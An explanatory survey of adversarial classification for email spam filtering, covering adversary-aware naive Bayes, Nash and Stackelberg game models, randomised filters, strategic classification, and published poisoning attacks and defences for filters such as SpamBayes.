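Suppose "seminar", "thesis" and "attached" occur in 0.5%, 0.5% and 5% of undisguised spam. Under naive Bayes, only one spam in 800,000 would contain all three. The aware filter's formula implies that every spam with this pitch will contain them by the time it arrives. This makes the probability of the message given spam 800,000 times as high, which adds 13.6 to the score and raises it from −0.1 to 13.5. Only about one legitimate message in 3,000 would contain all three words, so the padding has become strong evidence of spam, much as "V1agra" did once Graham's filter had been trained on it.

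The filter still lets real seminar invitations through. The message "seminar thesis attached" scores −5.5 and would get through even with any one of its words removed. A spammer would have had no reason to add any of those words, so the only possible original is the message itself, and its score doesn't change.

The aware filter delivers some messages that naive Bayes blocks, such as "cheap click", which scores 2.6. A spammer would never send this message as it is, because adding two words would disguise it. It can't be a disguised version of another message either, because a disguise has to get past naive Bayes. The formula therefore gives it a probability of zero under spam. If the message is legitimate, delivering it corrects a false positive.

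### Finding the possible originals

A message with 500 yes-or-no features could in principle have any of 2⁵⁰⁰ originals, too many for the filter to check. Dalvi and colleagues found two ways to narrow the search.

A spammer who minimises cost makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any single change in the disguise must bring the score back above the threshold. In the padded toy message, removing "attached" raises the score to 0.9, so a spammer could have added it. "Click" can't be part of a disguise, because removing it would lower the score.

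The more powerful result is a theorem about partly disguised messages. If x′ is the cheapest disguise of x, then x′ is also the cheapest disguise of any message made by applying only some of the changes that turn x into x′.

To prove this, suppose the partly changed message had a lower-cost disguise than x′, called x″. The spammer could then go from x to x″ through the partly changed message for less than the cost of reaching x′. Going directly from x to x″ can't cost more than that route, so x″ would also be a lower-cost disguise of x. This contradicts the assumption that x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of x.

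The filter can therefore test changes one at a time. If the message without "attached" would not have become x′, then no original that lacks "attached" could have become x′, whatever else was different about it. Testing 500 words takes 500 checks, and the filter then only has to consider combinations of the words that pass.

Not all of those combinations are real originals. Adding one of two easily added words may be the best way to get a message past the filter when it lacks only that word. If the message lacks both, adding one stronger word may take less effort than adding the pair, even though it takes more than adding either word alone. Counting every combination therefore gives an upper bound on the sum over altered originals, and counting only the originals that differ by a single change gives a lower bound. If the lower bound is high enough to justify blocking the message, or the upper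 bound is low enough to justify delivering it, the filter needs no further calculation.

Dalvi and colleagues relied on the lower bound in their experiments and found that it worked well. The toy message suggests why. Counting only the message itself and the three originals that lack one word makes the probability 418 times as high instead of 800,000 times, but that still raises the score to 5.9, far above the threshold of 0.

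### Three ways to disguise the mail

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections, Ling-Spam and Email-Data, using ten-fold cross-validation. They trained on nine tenths of the mail, tested on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every message. Ling-Spam is the linguistics mailing list collection that Androutsopoulos and colleagues had used. Email-Data contains 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs, and 789 spams.

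They simulated three kinds of spammer:

- One adds words at a cost of 1 each, up to about 20 words.
- One also adds words but pays 0.1 per character, as if sending text cost money. This allows about 200 characters.
- One replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each. The filter in this scenario counts how often each word occurs.

The table shows how many of the 481 Ling-Spam spams each filter missed at the three penalties for blocking a legitimate message.

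| Filter and mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, unaltered mail | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Aware filter, added words | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Naive Bayes, added words priced by length | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Aware filter, added words priced by length | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

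Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past naive Bayes, and the aware filter restored almost all of the lost detection. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages. Naive Bayes blocked two at the lowest penalty and one at each of the others, while the aware filter blocked only one, in the synonym scenario at the lowest penalty.

Dalvi and colleagues reported average utility, which has a maximum of 1. The aware filter sometimes scored far higher under attack than naive Bayes did without one. With the highest penalty for blocking a legitimate message, 1,000 points, the counts for the added-words attack give about 0.89 for the aware filter and 0.54 for naive Bayes on unaltered mail. But nearly all of that difference comes from one legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked, so the number of missed spams is a better guide to how well the defence works.

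On Email-Data, where more than half of the messages are spam, the attacks pushed naive Bayes's utility below zero, while the aware filter still caught a large percentage of the spam. Both filters did only slightly worse on Email-Data when Dalvi and colleagues trained them on Ling-Spam instead. The researchers took this as a sign that the filters could cope with ordinary changes in mail over time. However, the legitimate mail in the two datasets may not have been very different, since a linguistics list also carries job notices.

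The aware filter was fast enough to be practical, taking less than 5 milliseconds per email. The slowest calculation was the spammer's, which took about half a second per email when different words carried different penalties.

### Why the recovery is so complete

When the simulated spammer could add words, the aware filter missed 93 spams, about the same as the 94 that naive Bayes had missed before any attack. The spammer left those 94 messages alone because naive Bayes already delivered them, and the aware filter had little new evidence against them. The spammer disguised the other 387, and the aware filter caught them all. The defence thus restored naive Bayes's accuracy from before the attack but barely improved on it.

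The filter could anticipate the spammer's reply because the experiment made the attack perfectly predictable. The spammer followed a fixed rule, and the filter was built on that rule, with the same costs and naive Bayes weights. Every disguised message the filter received was exactly what the rule would produce from at least one original message.

The aware filter recovered less fully from synonyms, missing 70 more spams than naive Bayes had missed on unaltered mail. Dalvi and colleagues don't explain why, but synonyms probably leave weaker evidence of tampering. A word like "seminar" is so rare in undisguised spam that allowing for padding can change its significance by a factor of hundreds, while a synonym may be only a few times rarer than the word it replaces.

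### Why the repeated game never settles

A real spammer would respond to the new filter. Dalvi and colleagues simulated this on the Ling-Spam dataset, with a spammer who disguises spam by adding words. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on that filter's decisions about the previous round's mail, then calculates the least padding needed to get past the copy. The spammer starts from the original spam each time, so padding doesn't accumulate. The filter then uses the same copy in its adversary-aware calculation.

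The aware filter did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium. The filter's utility alternated between two values.

The cause is that innocent words go in and out of use. Suppose spammers pad their messages with "seminar" and "thesis" in one round. The next copy of the filter is trained on that mail and no longer counts those words as innocent, so the spammers switch to others. The following round's spam doesn't contain the first words, so a copy trained on that round's mail counts them as innocent again, and the spammers go back to them.

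Part of this happens because each copy in the simulation learns only from the latest round. A filter that kept older spam in its training data would retain what it had learned about "seminar" for longer, and the swings would probably be smaller. The simulated spammer also never learns to anticipate the aware filter's calculation. Dalvi and colleagues defended this simplification by showing that the naive Bayes copy performed about as well as the aware filter it imitated, so the spammer was at least responding to a competent filter.

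### What both sides have to know

The method rests on five assumptions:

1. Both sides know all the costs and utilities, as well as the naive Bayes model.
2. The spammer believes that the filter is ordinary naive Bayes and makes no allowance for disguises.
3. The filter's calculation takes for granted that the spammer chooses the best disguise.
4. The spammer has not interfered with the training mail.
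5. Changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps.

The proof of the subset theorem uses the fifth assumption, which holds for added words but may not hold for synonyms. If "bargain" can become "deal" and "deal" can become "trade", then two substitutions turn "bargain" into "trade", even though a thesaurus may not list them as synonyms. Dalvi and colleagues nevertheless treat the costs in all three scenarios as satisfying the assumption. The fourth assumption is also doubtful for a filter in use, because its training mail will already contain disguised spam.

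In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, since real attackers have to combine prior knowledge, observation and experiments. Their own results weaken the objection somewhat, because their simulated spammers usually found disguises nearly as good as the best one by using queries alone. But those disguises may contain different words from the best one, and the aware filter checks for specific disguises.

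The assumption about the filter is at least as demanding, because whoever runs it has to know what each word costs the spammer and how much a delivered message is worth to them. Both values vary between spammers. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that neither side is likely to know the other's parameters in practice. They thought each could make a rough guess, and left strategies that tolerate wrong guesses for future work.

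The second and third assumptions make the filter fragile. A spammer who knows about the aware filter could send "Refinance cheap click" without padding. Under the formula, no sensible spammer would send this message, because three added words would have disguised it. Its probability under spam is therefore zero, and the filter delivers it. Likewise, in the Ling-Spam experiment with added words, the aware filter would have delivered the 387 spams that naive Bayes caught if the spammer had left all the mail unchanged.

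The spammer can also evade the aware filter by padding with slightly different words. When all words are equally hard to add, the calculation assumes that the spammer starts with the most innocent word not already in the message. If the spammer skips that word and uses the next best ones, the result matches no predicted disguise, so the aware filter falls back on the ordinary naive Bayes score, which the padding has already brought below the threshold. The spammer loses very little by avoiding one word in a vocabulary of thousands.

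Blocking every message that either naive Bayes or the aware filter blocks would catch the unpadded message, but it would also bring back the false positives that the aware filter had corrected. The unexpected padding would still get past both filters.

Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton point out in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* that the spammer in this model responds to naive Bayes and never to the adaptive filter, and they study the equilibrium instead. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review of Bayesian approaches, describes the method as "forward myopic" and considers it unrealistic in security to assume that each side knows the other's parameters.

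### Allowing for an uncertain spammer

One remedy is to replace the single predicted disguise with a range of possible ones. Naveiro and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, assume that whoever runs the filter has only a rough idea of what the spammer wants and believes. They simulate many spammers with slightly different preferences and beliefs, and count how often each original x turns into the observed message x′. The sum then becomes a weighted one:

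P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x becomes x′) × P(x | spam)

In the original method, every weight is either 0 or 1. If weights can also fall in between, a message that most spammers would have disguised can still count as possible spam, because some spammers might have sent it unchanged.

Naveiro and colleagues tested such a filter on 4,601 emails, using 54 words as features and a spammer who could add at most one word. Under attack, their filter classified 91.9% of the messages correctly, compared with 76.1% for naive Bayes. When the spammer could add two words, naive Bayes missed every spam message in the Ling-Spam dataset, while their filter missed 5.7%. Their filter did worse on mail from Enron, missing 30.5% of the spam and blocking 13.2% of the legitimate messages.

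They also tested the filter when it was wrong about the spammer, by varying the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. They compared it with a version that assumed both sides shared the same estimate. The two performed similarly when the spammer behaved as expected. As the spammer's estimates moved further from what was expected, the version that assumed shared knowledge lost accuracy, while their filter stayed above 87% throughout. This supports modelling uncertainty, but the test varied only one of the things a filter might get wrong, and the spammer could still only add a word.

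The extra realism also takes more computation. The filter has to simulate the spammer's choice for every possible original message, and the number of originals grows rapidly with the number of words the spammer may change. Naveiro and colleagues reduced the work by sampling the originals. With half of them, accuracy in the one-word test fell only from 91.9% to 90.5%.

Neither method covers tricks missing from its list of possible changes. A filter designed for added words does not account for a sales pitch in an image. Because spammers are resourceful and unpredictable, Dalvi and colleagues did not expect to automate the contest fully, and they suggested letting people add new features to the filter in each round.

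## Equilibria between filter and spammer

The contest that Dalvi and colleagues simulated never settled, because spammers kept returning to words the filter had forgotten. If such a contest had a stable outcome, an email service could work out how well its filter would perform once spammers had finished adapting.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Suppose spammers can pad a message with either "seminar" or "thesis". The filter can distrust only one of these words, since distrusting both would block too many real invitations. Spam gets through if it is padded with the word the filter still trusts. If the filter distrusts "seminar", spammers switch to "thesis", and when the filter responds by distrusting "thesis", they switch back. No fixed pair of choices is therefore an equilibrium, but there is one in which each side picks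 a word at random with equal probability, and half of the spam gets through.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first, and the other sees that choice before responding. If the filter commits to treating one particular word as a sign of spam, all the spam gets through, but only half gets through if the filter commits to choosing the word at random for each message.

### Who moves first

Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, assumed that filter and spammer choose at the same time. Their 2011 paper, *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, explained that playing the Nash equilibrium is safe for the filter only if the equilibrium is unique, the spammer plays it too, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter before sending. A spammer who can send test messages violates the last condition.

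The Stackelberg game in which the filter moves first is therefore the better model of a filter that stays unchanged for weeks. It is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes spammers know the weights exactly. If the filter retrains about as often as spammers rewrite their templates, neither side sees the other's next move before choosing its own, and a repeated simultaneous game may fit better.

### The prediction game

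Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, give the fullest account of the simultaneous game. The filter chooses its weights, and the senders choose how to change the training messages, which stand in for future mail. With y = +1 for spam, y = −1 for legitimate mail and a threshold of 0, one version has these costs:

filter's cost = average of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + (ρ_f / 2) × sum of squared weights

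senders' cost = average of log(1 + e^score) + (ρ_s / 2) × average squared change to a message

The filter's objective is that of a maximum entropy filter with a penalty on large weights. The model treats all senders, honest or not, as a single player, whose loss grows with the score whatever the label, because no sender wants their mail blocked. A large ρ_s heavily penalizes changing a message.

The filter's operator and the spammer want opposite scores for spam, but both want legitimate mail to score low. The game therefore differs from worst-case training, where anything that hurts the filter helps the spammer.

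The senders' best reply is easiest to see in a simpler version from the 2011 paper, in which their loss is just the score. They then subtract 1/ρ_s times each word's weight from that word's feature, which lowers every score by

(sum of squared weights) / ρ_s

The toy filter's squared weights add up to 22.8. With ρ_s = 4, the score of "Refinance cheap click" falls by 5.7, from 5.4 to −0.3, and the filter delivers the message. With ρ_s = 8, the score falls by only 2.85, to 2.55, and the filter still blocks the message.

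A filter that moves first can account for how larger weights give senders more to gain from each change, whereas in the simultaneous game it treats the senders' changes as fixed. Brückner and Scheffer showed that if the filter uses the hinge loss, the simpler game reduces to a support vector machine that requires a larger margin for spam than for legitimate mail. As ρ_s grows, the difference between the margins disappears, leaving an ordinary support vector machine.

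The reply also shows a weakness of the model. With ρ_s = 4, the sender reduces "refinance" from 1 to 0.3 and raises "seminar" from 0 to 0.625, but a real message either contains a word or doesn't. Brückner and colleagues argued that allowing fractional values typically makes the filter more defensive than necessary, though still less defensive than worst-case training would.

### When there is exactly one equilibrium

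The game has at least one equilibrium if both losses are smooth and convex, the penalties curve upward everywhere, and the possible weights and messages form bounded convex sets. If there is more than one equilibrium, the filter may play its part of one while the senders play their part of another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

The 2009 paper had a theorem about when the equilibrium is unique, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The proof split a matrix into two parts and showed that all the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, but this does not guarantee the same for their sum. The corrected theorem requires the two losses to have the same curvature at every score. The logistic losses above meet this requirement, because log(1 + e^score) and log(1 + e^(−score)) differ by exactly the score, which is a straight line. If all messages count equally, it is then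 sufficient that

ρ_f × ρ_s ≥ 1

The easier it is for senders to change their messages, the more strongly the filter has to penalise large weights. To meet the condition, ρ_f must be at least 0.125 if ρ_s is 8, and at least 2 if ρ_s is 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests on 400 emails, repeated runs from different starting points still reached the same equilibrium when the product of ρ_f and ρ_s was a quarter of the required value. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or moved towards different equilibria.

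Brückner and colleagues used two algorithms to find the equilibrium. The first calculates each side's best reply to the other's current choice and moves both sides part of the way there, whereas the 2004 simulation moved all the way to the latest reply each time. The algorithm chooses a step that reduces the total loss the two sides could still avoid by switching, which is zero only at the equilibrium. The second algorithm doesn't calculate best replies. It takes a trial step that would lower each side's loss, recalculates the slopes at the new point, and uses those slopes for the real step.

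Finding a Stackelberg equilibrium means minimising a cost for the filter that depends on the solution of the senders' problem. Such problems are hard even when all their costs and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer made their problem manageable by letting features take any value. The filter's weights then fix the direction in which each message moves, so a single number describes how the sender changes it. Standard software can find a locally optimal solution, but it may not be the best one overall.

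### Tests on mail collected over time

Brückner and colleagues first tested their filters against simulated senders who played the equilibrium strategy. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and scored it by the F-measure, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam). The table compares an ordinary maximum entropy filter with its Nash version on four collections.

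| Collection | Ordinary, unaltered mail | Ordinary, altered mail | Nash, unaltered mail | Nash, altered mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email service provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| The researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 (public) | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter did better on altered mail in every collection, but on the researchers' own mail it gained only 0.009 under attack and lost 0.017 without one, so the loss outweighs the gain unless attacks are common. At equilibrium, the simulated senders left legitimate mail mostly unchanged. In the service provider's collection, they added about 22 words to the average spam message and removed 31, but made fewer than two changes to the average legitimate message.

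In the more realistic test, which had no simulated attack, Brückner and colleagues trained the filters on some of the oldest messages in each of four collections and tested them on later mail from 20 successive periods. This gave 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. The Nash support vector machine was significantly better than the ordinary one in 65 comparisons and significantly worse in 2. It was significantly better than the ordinary maximum entropy filter in 71 and significantly worse in 2. The Nash maximum entropy filter was significantly better than its ordinary counterpart in 59 and significantly worse in 5.

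These counts don't measure how large the differences were. The advantage shrank as the training sets grew, and a large email service has far more than 400 messages to learn from. Training also took up to 150 times as long. On the TREC collection, which covers only a few months, the methods performed about equally well.

In a similar test, Brückner and Scheffer found that the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss beat the ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. Against the Nash filter, it won 16 and lost 14. This near tie doesn't show which game describes spammers better, because the people who sent the test mail were reacting to the filters of the time and had never probed the ones being tested.

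### Choosing features by their value at equilibrium

Kantarcioglu and colleagues reversed the order of moves, so that the spammer first changes the distribution of spam and the filter then picks the best classifier for the new mail. Brückner and Scheffer objected that this makes the filter's task too easy, since the spammer reveals the attack in advance. The model is still a fair description of a filter that retrains after each campaign.

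The spammer earns 1 for each delivered spam, minus a penalty that grows with the size of the change. Kantarcioglu and colleagues simulated the game with six numerical features and searched for the spammer's best change by trial and error. When the filter's penalty was the same for both kinds of mistake, unchanged spam earned an average of 0.193 per message. When changes carried no penalty, the average rose to 0.495. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of change, it was 0.204, only slightly more than for unchanged spam.

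They concluded that designers should choose the features that work best at equilibrium, after spammers have responded. For example, a word might identify 95% of today's spam but only 40% once spammers avoid it, while a property of the sending server identifies 80% now and 75% later. The word would do better in a test on today's mail, but the server property would be the better choice at equilibrium. Their real examples were checks on senders' network addresses and the blocking of direct mail from home computers, which are expensive for spammers to get around. The simulation varied only the costs and did not compare sets of features.

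### When one word can replace another

Designers usually discard weak features so that a filter doesn't learn chance patterns in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, showed that discarding them can help an attacker. In their model, an attacker can replace a word with an equivalent one, such as a synonym or a misspelling, without adding to the attack cost. Lowd and Meek's attack cost counts the same replacement as two changes, one word removed and one added.

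If the toy filter's designer had discarded "remortgage" because it was rare, a spammer could replace "refinance" with it and lower the score by 2.8 without weakening the offer. The spammer would gain less from this substitution if the filter kept both words.

Li and Vorobeychik trained naive Bayes filters, support vector machines and neural networks with different numbers of features, keeping the words whose frequencies differed most between the two classes. The best number of features tended to be higher under attack than in ordinary testing, and using too few could do much more damage when spammers substituted words.

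Their simplest remedy is to merge equivalent words into one feature. This often worked well on Enron mail but relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. It also requires a list of equivalent words, and a spammer may know substitutes that the designer doesn't.

The other remedy in Li and Vorobeychik's *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018) is a Stackelberg game in which every spam message represents a separate spammer who wants to stay close to that message. The filter's problem becomes an integer program with a constraint for each possible attack. To keep this manageable, they grouped the spammers into 100 clusters and added attacks only as simulated spammers found them. The resulting filter made fewer errors than the Stackelberg filters from 2011 in all their tests, and it used more features when the attacker was stronger. However, the simulated attacker followed the same model that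 the filter had trained against. Li and Vorobeychik also acknowledged that the method scales only to dozens of features, far fewer than a real spam filter uses.

### Filters that choose at random

The game with "seminar" and "thesis" suggests that a filter should be unpredictable. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, examined a service that has two filters and uses filter 1 with probability p for each message. The filters disagree on a share Δ of the mail. A spammer who has tailored a message to evade one filter always succeeds against it, and succeeds against the other with probability 1 − Δ. The chances of delivery are therefore

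tailored to filter 1: p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ) = 1 − Δ + pΔ

tailored to filter 2: (1 − p) + p(1 − Δ) = 1 − pΔ

The spammer chooses whichever is higher. The service does best with p = 1/2, which makes both equal to 1 − Δ/2, even if one filter is much more accurate than the other.

The gain is small if both filters are accurate. Two filters that are each wrong on 5% of the mail can disagree on at most 10%, so at least 95% of tailored messages still get through. Vorobeychik and Li concluded, surprisingly, that more accurate filters do worse against such attacks, though they did not recommend using inaccurate ones.

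That conclusion depends on measuring disagreement on ordinary mail. A filter that gives little weight to "seminar" and one that gives little weight to "thesis" may agree on nearly all ordinary mail and still disagree on every padded message. Choosing between them at random would then stop half of the attacks. Two filters built to fail on different disguises should therefore give more protection than the formula implies.

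Vorobeychik and Li found that when attackers don't tailor messages to a particular filter, the service should usually use the more accurate filter. They thought most spam was closer to this case, and that randomising between filters was better suited to phishing aimed at particular people.

### Not knowing the spammer's costs

All these calculations depend on the size of the spammer's penalty for changing a message. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this penalty's weight, ρ_s, by tuning it on the newest training mail, but it had almost no effect on performance on that mail. They settled on 8 for one Nash filter and 2 for the other, values that generally worked well.

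Adversarial risk analysis, a Bayesian approach, replaces the single guess with a probability distribution, as Naveiro and colleagues did in their version of the 2004 filter. Suppose the toy filter's designer thinks ρ_s is equally likely to be 4 or 16. A spammer with ρ_s = 4 lowers the score of "Refinance cheap click" from 5.4 to −0.3 and gets through, while one with ρ_s = 16 lowers it only to 4.0. If the designer used the average, 10, they would expect a score of 3.1, safely above the threshold. Using the distribution, they would expect half of these spammers to succeed, and could decide whether lowering the threshold to −0.4 is worth the extra false positives.

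The distribution is still partly a guess, but a designer who accounts for uncertainty about the spammer will at least prepare for more than one kind.

### People who adapt to a classifier

Research on strategic classification applies the Stackelberg game to people who change their behaviour because a classifier judges them. Suppose a lender wants to accept applicants whose true credit score, before any manipulation, is at least 600, and everyone can easily inflate their score by up to 50 points. The lender can set the cutoff at 650, which only those applicants can reach. The decisions are then correct, but qualified applicants with true scores below 650 have to inflate their scores to be accepted.

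The cutoff stops working if some people can inflate their scores more than others. An applicant with a true score of 580 who can add 80 points gets the loan, while one with 620 who can add only 20 does not. Some changes are also worth encouraging. Paying off a debt may raise an applicant's score and make them a safer borrower, whereas a spam message with "seminar" added is still an advertisement.

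Honest email senders face a mild form of the same burden. Brückner and colleagues noted that most people don't change how they write because of spam filters, but that publishers of legitimate newsletters have to be careful not to trigger them.

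## Retraining and the attacks on training data

Designing a filter to anticipate spammers requires estimating what they want and the drawbacks for them of each change they might make. Retraining takes only recent mail that people have sorted correctly, and it was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective against good word attacks.

Retraining works because padding changes the word counts. Suppose "seminar" occurs in 6% of legitimate mail and 0.5% of spam, so its weight in the toy filter is −2.5. If spammers add it to one spam in twenty and the filter retrains on that mail, the word now occurs in about 5.5% of spam. Its weight rises to −0.1, which makes it almost useless as padding.

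To test this, Lowd and Meek split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded the spam in the first half with words picked at random from the 1,000-word lists that their First-N and Best-N algorithms had found, stopping as soon as the filter delivered the message. If 100 words were not enough, they left the spam unaltered. They then added these 5,000 messages to the 500,000 original training messages, duplicating them to give them more weight, and tested the retrained filters on the other half. The table shows the change in the amount of spam blocked under attack, relative to the original filter without an attack.

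| Filter and word list | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, First-N | 62.5% less | 0.02% more |
| Naive Bayes, Best-N | 87.2% less | 1.4% more |
| Maximum entropy, First-N | 99.8% less | 0.3% more |
| Maximum entropy, Best-N | 99.9% less | 0.15% less |

The retrained filters also blocked slightly more unpadded spam than before. But Lowd and Meek tried between 1 and 100 copies of the new messages and kept the number that worked best on the test mail, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

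A bigger problem is that the word lists came from queries to the original filter, and Lowd and Meek report no new search against the retrained one. Their result shows that a filter can learn to discount 1,000 words after training on spam that contains them, but not what happens when spammers look for other words. That search may not take long, since First-N found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 queries in more than 60% of runs. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

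### A spammer who adapts after each retraining

In *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, a thesis that Lowd supervised, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda (2018) simulated a spammer who responded to the filter each time it was trained. The simulation began by training a maximum entropy filter on the first of ten batches of about 3,000 emails. The spammer, who knew all the filter's weights, then altered the spam in the next batch within a fixed budget, after which the filter was retrained and the cycle repeated.

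When the spammer removed incriminating words, filters trained on all the altered mail so far did best. Every filter did worse as the spammer's budget grew. When the spammer added innocent words, filters trained on all earlier batches did about equally well whether or not the spam in those batches had been altered, while filters trained only on the latest batch did poorly.

So a filter that retrains often should also keep its old mail. This fits the simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, in which the filter kept forgetting words and relearning them. The thesis is weak evidence about real mail, though, because its legitimate messages came from Enron and were much older than most of the spam. The filters could partly rely on signs of age, such as newer character encodings.

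### Making ordinary words incriminating

Retraining also gives spammers some control over the weights. If they add "seminar" to one spam in ten instead of one in twenty, the word's weight rises to +0.6. A real invitation containing "seminar", "Monday" and "click" then scores 1.2 instead of −1.9, and the toy filter blocks it.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, measured this effect on the Ling-Spam collection. They added about 100 words to every spam message, drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words, and trained naive Bayes filters on the result. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84.7% to 67.1% for a filter that used every word, and from 94.5% to 84.5% for one that used only the most informative words. These figures imply that the first filter blocked about 235 of the 2,412 legitimate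 messages, up from roughly 87.

The spammers in this experiment gained nothing directly, because the poisoned filters caught every spam. They would benefit only if users got tired of losing legitimate mail and switched the filter off. All the most active spammers would also have to take part. Stern and colleagues compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, because once common words count as evidence of spam, a spammer who leaves them out gets more mail through than those who keep adding them. A filter already trained on a lot of clean mail would also change only slowly.

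As a defence, Stern and colleagues proposed moving a word's spam probability towards 0.5 if a stranger could guess that the recipient uses it. Names and words tied to personal interests would keep their full weight. Graham had expected these words to protect personal filters from padding.

Against a filter with a design flaw, one spammer can do similar damage with very few messages. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes an attack on POPFile, which counted every repetition of a word. Guillion and Graham-Cumming added "thanks", "next" and "end" 1,000 times to each of three spam messages, and all three got through. The user then marked them as spam, as the filter's designers recommend, which caused POPFile to block a short legitimate email whose sender thanked the recipient for a message and promised to look at it next week. Guillion and Graham-Cumming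 had picked the words to match that email, and the attack would fail if the filter limited how many times it counts a word in one message.

### Diluting the evidence against spam

Poisoning can also help spam get through. In 2006, Graham-Cumming tested an attack that makes incriminating words look rarer in spam. Suppose "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and has a weight of 3.5. If the filter then learns from 9,000 more spams that each contain only a meaningless word, "cash" occurs in 200 of 10,000, and its weight drops to 1.2. Every other known word also loses 2.3. The filter's constant rises by 2.3 because spam now seems ten times as common, but a spam with several known words loses more than that, so its total score falls.

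Graham-Cumming used a naive Bayes filter that retrained on every message, with its own classification as the label. For each of 3,417 real spam messages, he sent the filter up to 100 extra messages, each with a genuine spam header and one random eight-letter word. With all 341,700 extra messages, the filter caught just under 97% of the real spam, down from 99.8%, so 101 more spam messages got through. The attack took about 3,400 extra messages for each additional spam message delivered. He called the attack impractical and easy to defeat, for instance by deleting rare words from the filter's database.

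### How SpamBayes learns, and how to mislead it

The attacks with the best results were on SpamBayes, the filter that Wittel and Wu had evaded with common words. It first gives each word w a raw score:

P(w) = N_L × N_S(w) / [N_L × N_S(w) + N_S × N_L(w)]

Here N_S and N_L are the numbers of spam and legitimate training messages, and N_S(w) and N_L(w) are the numbers that contain the word. For "cash", the result is 0.971, the same as Graham's figure. SpamBayes then makes allowance for rare words:

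f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score of a word the filter has never seen, and s sets how much evidence it takes to move a word's score away from x. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word that has appeared in one spam message and nowhere else scores 0.75 instead of 1.

To score a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

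message score = (1 + A − B) / 2

A is close to 1 if the words point to spam, and B is close to 1 if they point to legitimate mail. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate up to a score of 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the attacker can write any text but can't choose the headers, and that the victim always labels the attack messages as spam. Because those labels are correct, labeling messages carefully doesn't protect the filter.

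In their dictionary attack, each message contains a whole dictionary. With the same x and s, a word that occurs in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spams scores about 0.01. After SpamBayes trains on 101 attack messages, the word occurs in 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.66. An attacker can do this with 1% of the training mail because most words are rare even in legitimate mail.

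*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives detailed results for training sets of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them from the attacker. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

| Words in the attack messages | Delivered | Unsure | Blocked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet | 47% | 29% | 24% |
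| Every possible word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The last row is a theoretical limit, but even the dictionary makes the filter useless to most people. The Usenet list does more damage because it includes slang and common misspellings.

The attack is larger than the figure of 1% suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack messages made up 2% of a larger training set, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail together. A filter could exclude emails as long as a dictionary from its training data.

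Their focused attack is harder to spot. The attacker wants to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words the email will probably use. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to 5,000 ordinary ones and repeated the test for 20 target emails. An attacker who guessed 30% of the target email's words changed the email's classification 60% of the time, and a well-informed attacker kept the email out of the inbox 90% of the time. Partial guesses work because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

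### Screening messages and moving thresholds

One of the two defences Nelson and colleagues tried, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each message before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the message, compares them on mail whose labels are known, and discards the message if training on it causes unusually many errors.

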